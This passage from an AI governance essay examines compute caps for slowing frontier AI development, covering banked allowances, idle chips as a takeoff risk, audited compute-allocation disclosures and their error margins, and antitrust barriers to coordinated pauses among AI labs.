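Gan points out that a cap on compute also leaves the risk uncertain, because it fixes the dates of development and lets the risk depend on how productive safety research is. A monthly limit on risk fixes the risk and lets the dates depend on that productivity. In Gan's scenario, a regulator that promises both a risk of about 1% a month and a delay of no more than 12 months can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

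### Saved allowances and unused chips

Carbon markets usually let companies bank allowances, or save them for later years, and Bornstein and Bedi would allow the same for inference. Banking training allowances would help a developer whose large run is a year away, and it wouldn't require the promises that swaps between rivals do. But it could concentrate a lot of training in a short time. If A saved half of its 15 units in each of four half-years, it could use 45 in the fifth. If saved units lost 20% of their value every half-year, it could use only about 33. The regulator could also limit how many saved units a developer may use at once.

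Chips accumulate even if allowances expire. The AI Futures Project calls compute held back from capabilities research "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapses. Its scenario for an international deal includes a way for countries to destroy each other's compute if the deal collapses. The group considers this less important for a domestic cap.

Suppose a developer stops all capabilities research for 12 months while its compute quadruples, then goes back to spending half of its compute on research. Under Gan's formulas, the takeoff period would last about 11 months instead of 18, so the year's pause would delay the end of takeoff by only about 5 months. To keep the full 12-month delay, the developer would have to restart research with one-eighth of its compute, which is the same number of chips as half was a year earlier. A cap should therefore return developers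 to their old amount of research compute after a pause, not their old percentage. The calculation assumes they keep buying chips at the same rate, which they might not do if they expected a long pause.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if a regulator delays only training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods that they can't yet use. The next approved run could then bring a sudden jump in capability, and rivals or foreign governments could steal the methods in the meantime. This is a reason to limit experiments as well as large runs.

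### How auditors would check the claims

All of these limits need someone to verify how developers use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) set out the most detailed plan, for "verified compute allocation disclosures", on the website *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

The developer first records every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the hours used, the type of chip, when the job ran, and the person or account responsible. Depending on the job, the entry also identifies the model, the code or data, and any other jobs that the job started.

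Next, the developer converts hours on different chips into a common unit and classifies each job using a mix of AI and human judgement. Capabilities research includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also helps safety. The developer separately estimates how much of its compute was idle. In the paper's example, 2% of compute serves customers but also feeds back into training.

The developer then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates, possible mistakes and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If a tenth of that compute was actually used for capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including some of it, though readers would still have to recognise it from the description.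 Dean and Larsen want developers to be legally liable for these reports, for example by including them in their financial disclosures.

Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report. Lifland divides this task into confirming that the developer is using its visible compute as it claims, and confirming that it has no compute the auditor can't see.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak for a binding slowdown, because developers would then be under great pressure to misreport. They estimate that with additional measures auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of a developer's total compute, a reported 15% for capabilities research could be as much as 21%, or two-fifths more than the limit. If it means 6% of the reported research, the true figure would be at most about 16%. A regulator would need to know which meaning is right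 before setting the cap. The estimate is their own, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

Even a perfect audit would reveal only some of the facts that matter to a bargain over allowances:

| Private fact | What an audit can establish |
|---|---|
| How many chips a developer has | The number and type, if the audit covers every site |
| How much it spends on capabilities research | The amount, subject to error and disputes over definitions |
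| The size and start of a training run | Both, once the run is under way |
| The planned date of its next run | What internal plans say, which may change |
| The value of its next run | At most, the developer's own forecast |
| What it expects from continued racing | Very little |

Regular disclosures would show when Anthropic's delayed pretraining run began, which would answer part of the complaint from Tech Trenches. They wouldn't prove that the company had intended to start in November. Embedded evaluators might find earlier documents that gave that date, but a developer that expected compensation for delays would have a reason to write ambitious plans.

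The value of a training run is even harder to check, because it depends on future sales and on models that don't exist yet. An auditor can check that a forecast matches what executives told their board, but can't tell whether the forecast is right. So the regulator should base free allowances on chips or past use, which auditors can measure, and use auctions, trades or a fixed budget of claims to find out whose run is most urgent.

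### Can developers divide compute among themselves?

American antitrust law may prevent developers from agreeing on allowances without government involvement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. The law firm Holland & Knight lists agreements to restrict output or allocate markets among these, and thinks a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. A table giving each developer its share of a compute cap would be especially hard to distinguish from a cartel's quotas.

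Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares several ways to organise a pause. A developer that decides alone to stop takes little legal risk, because it has agreed nothing with its competitors. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Each developer could instead sign its own contract with a common auditor, whose tests would decide when they all had to stop. That is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Firm commitments, verification and penalties make a pause reliable, but they are also good evidence that an agreement exists.

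Safety may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. Felstead describes a case in which an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument when the danger is as large as the one from AI, but developers who relied on that argument would risk years of litigation and triple damages. Holland & Knight says existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

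In September, Amodei asked for government support, including mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with its competitors. A compute cap would probably be safest if a public agency set the total, gave out the allowances and wrote the rules for trading them. Developers could still argue to the agency for larger allowances, but they wouldn't settle the division in private.

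In September 2026, four people who use AI products filed a federal lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to NPR, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which will delay improvements to the subscriptions that customers pay for. Several of the companies' leaders had publicly supported a slowdown that month, but a claim under Section 1 requires an agreement, and executives can express similar views without making one. A signed agreement to divide compute would be much stronger evidence than those public statements.
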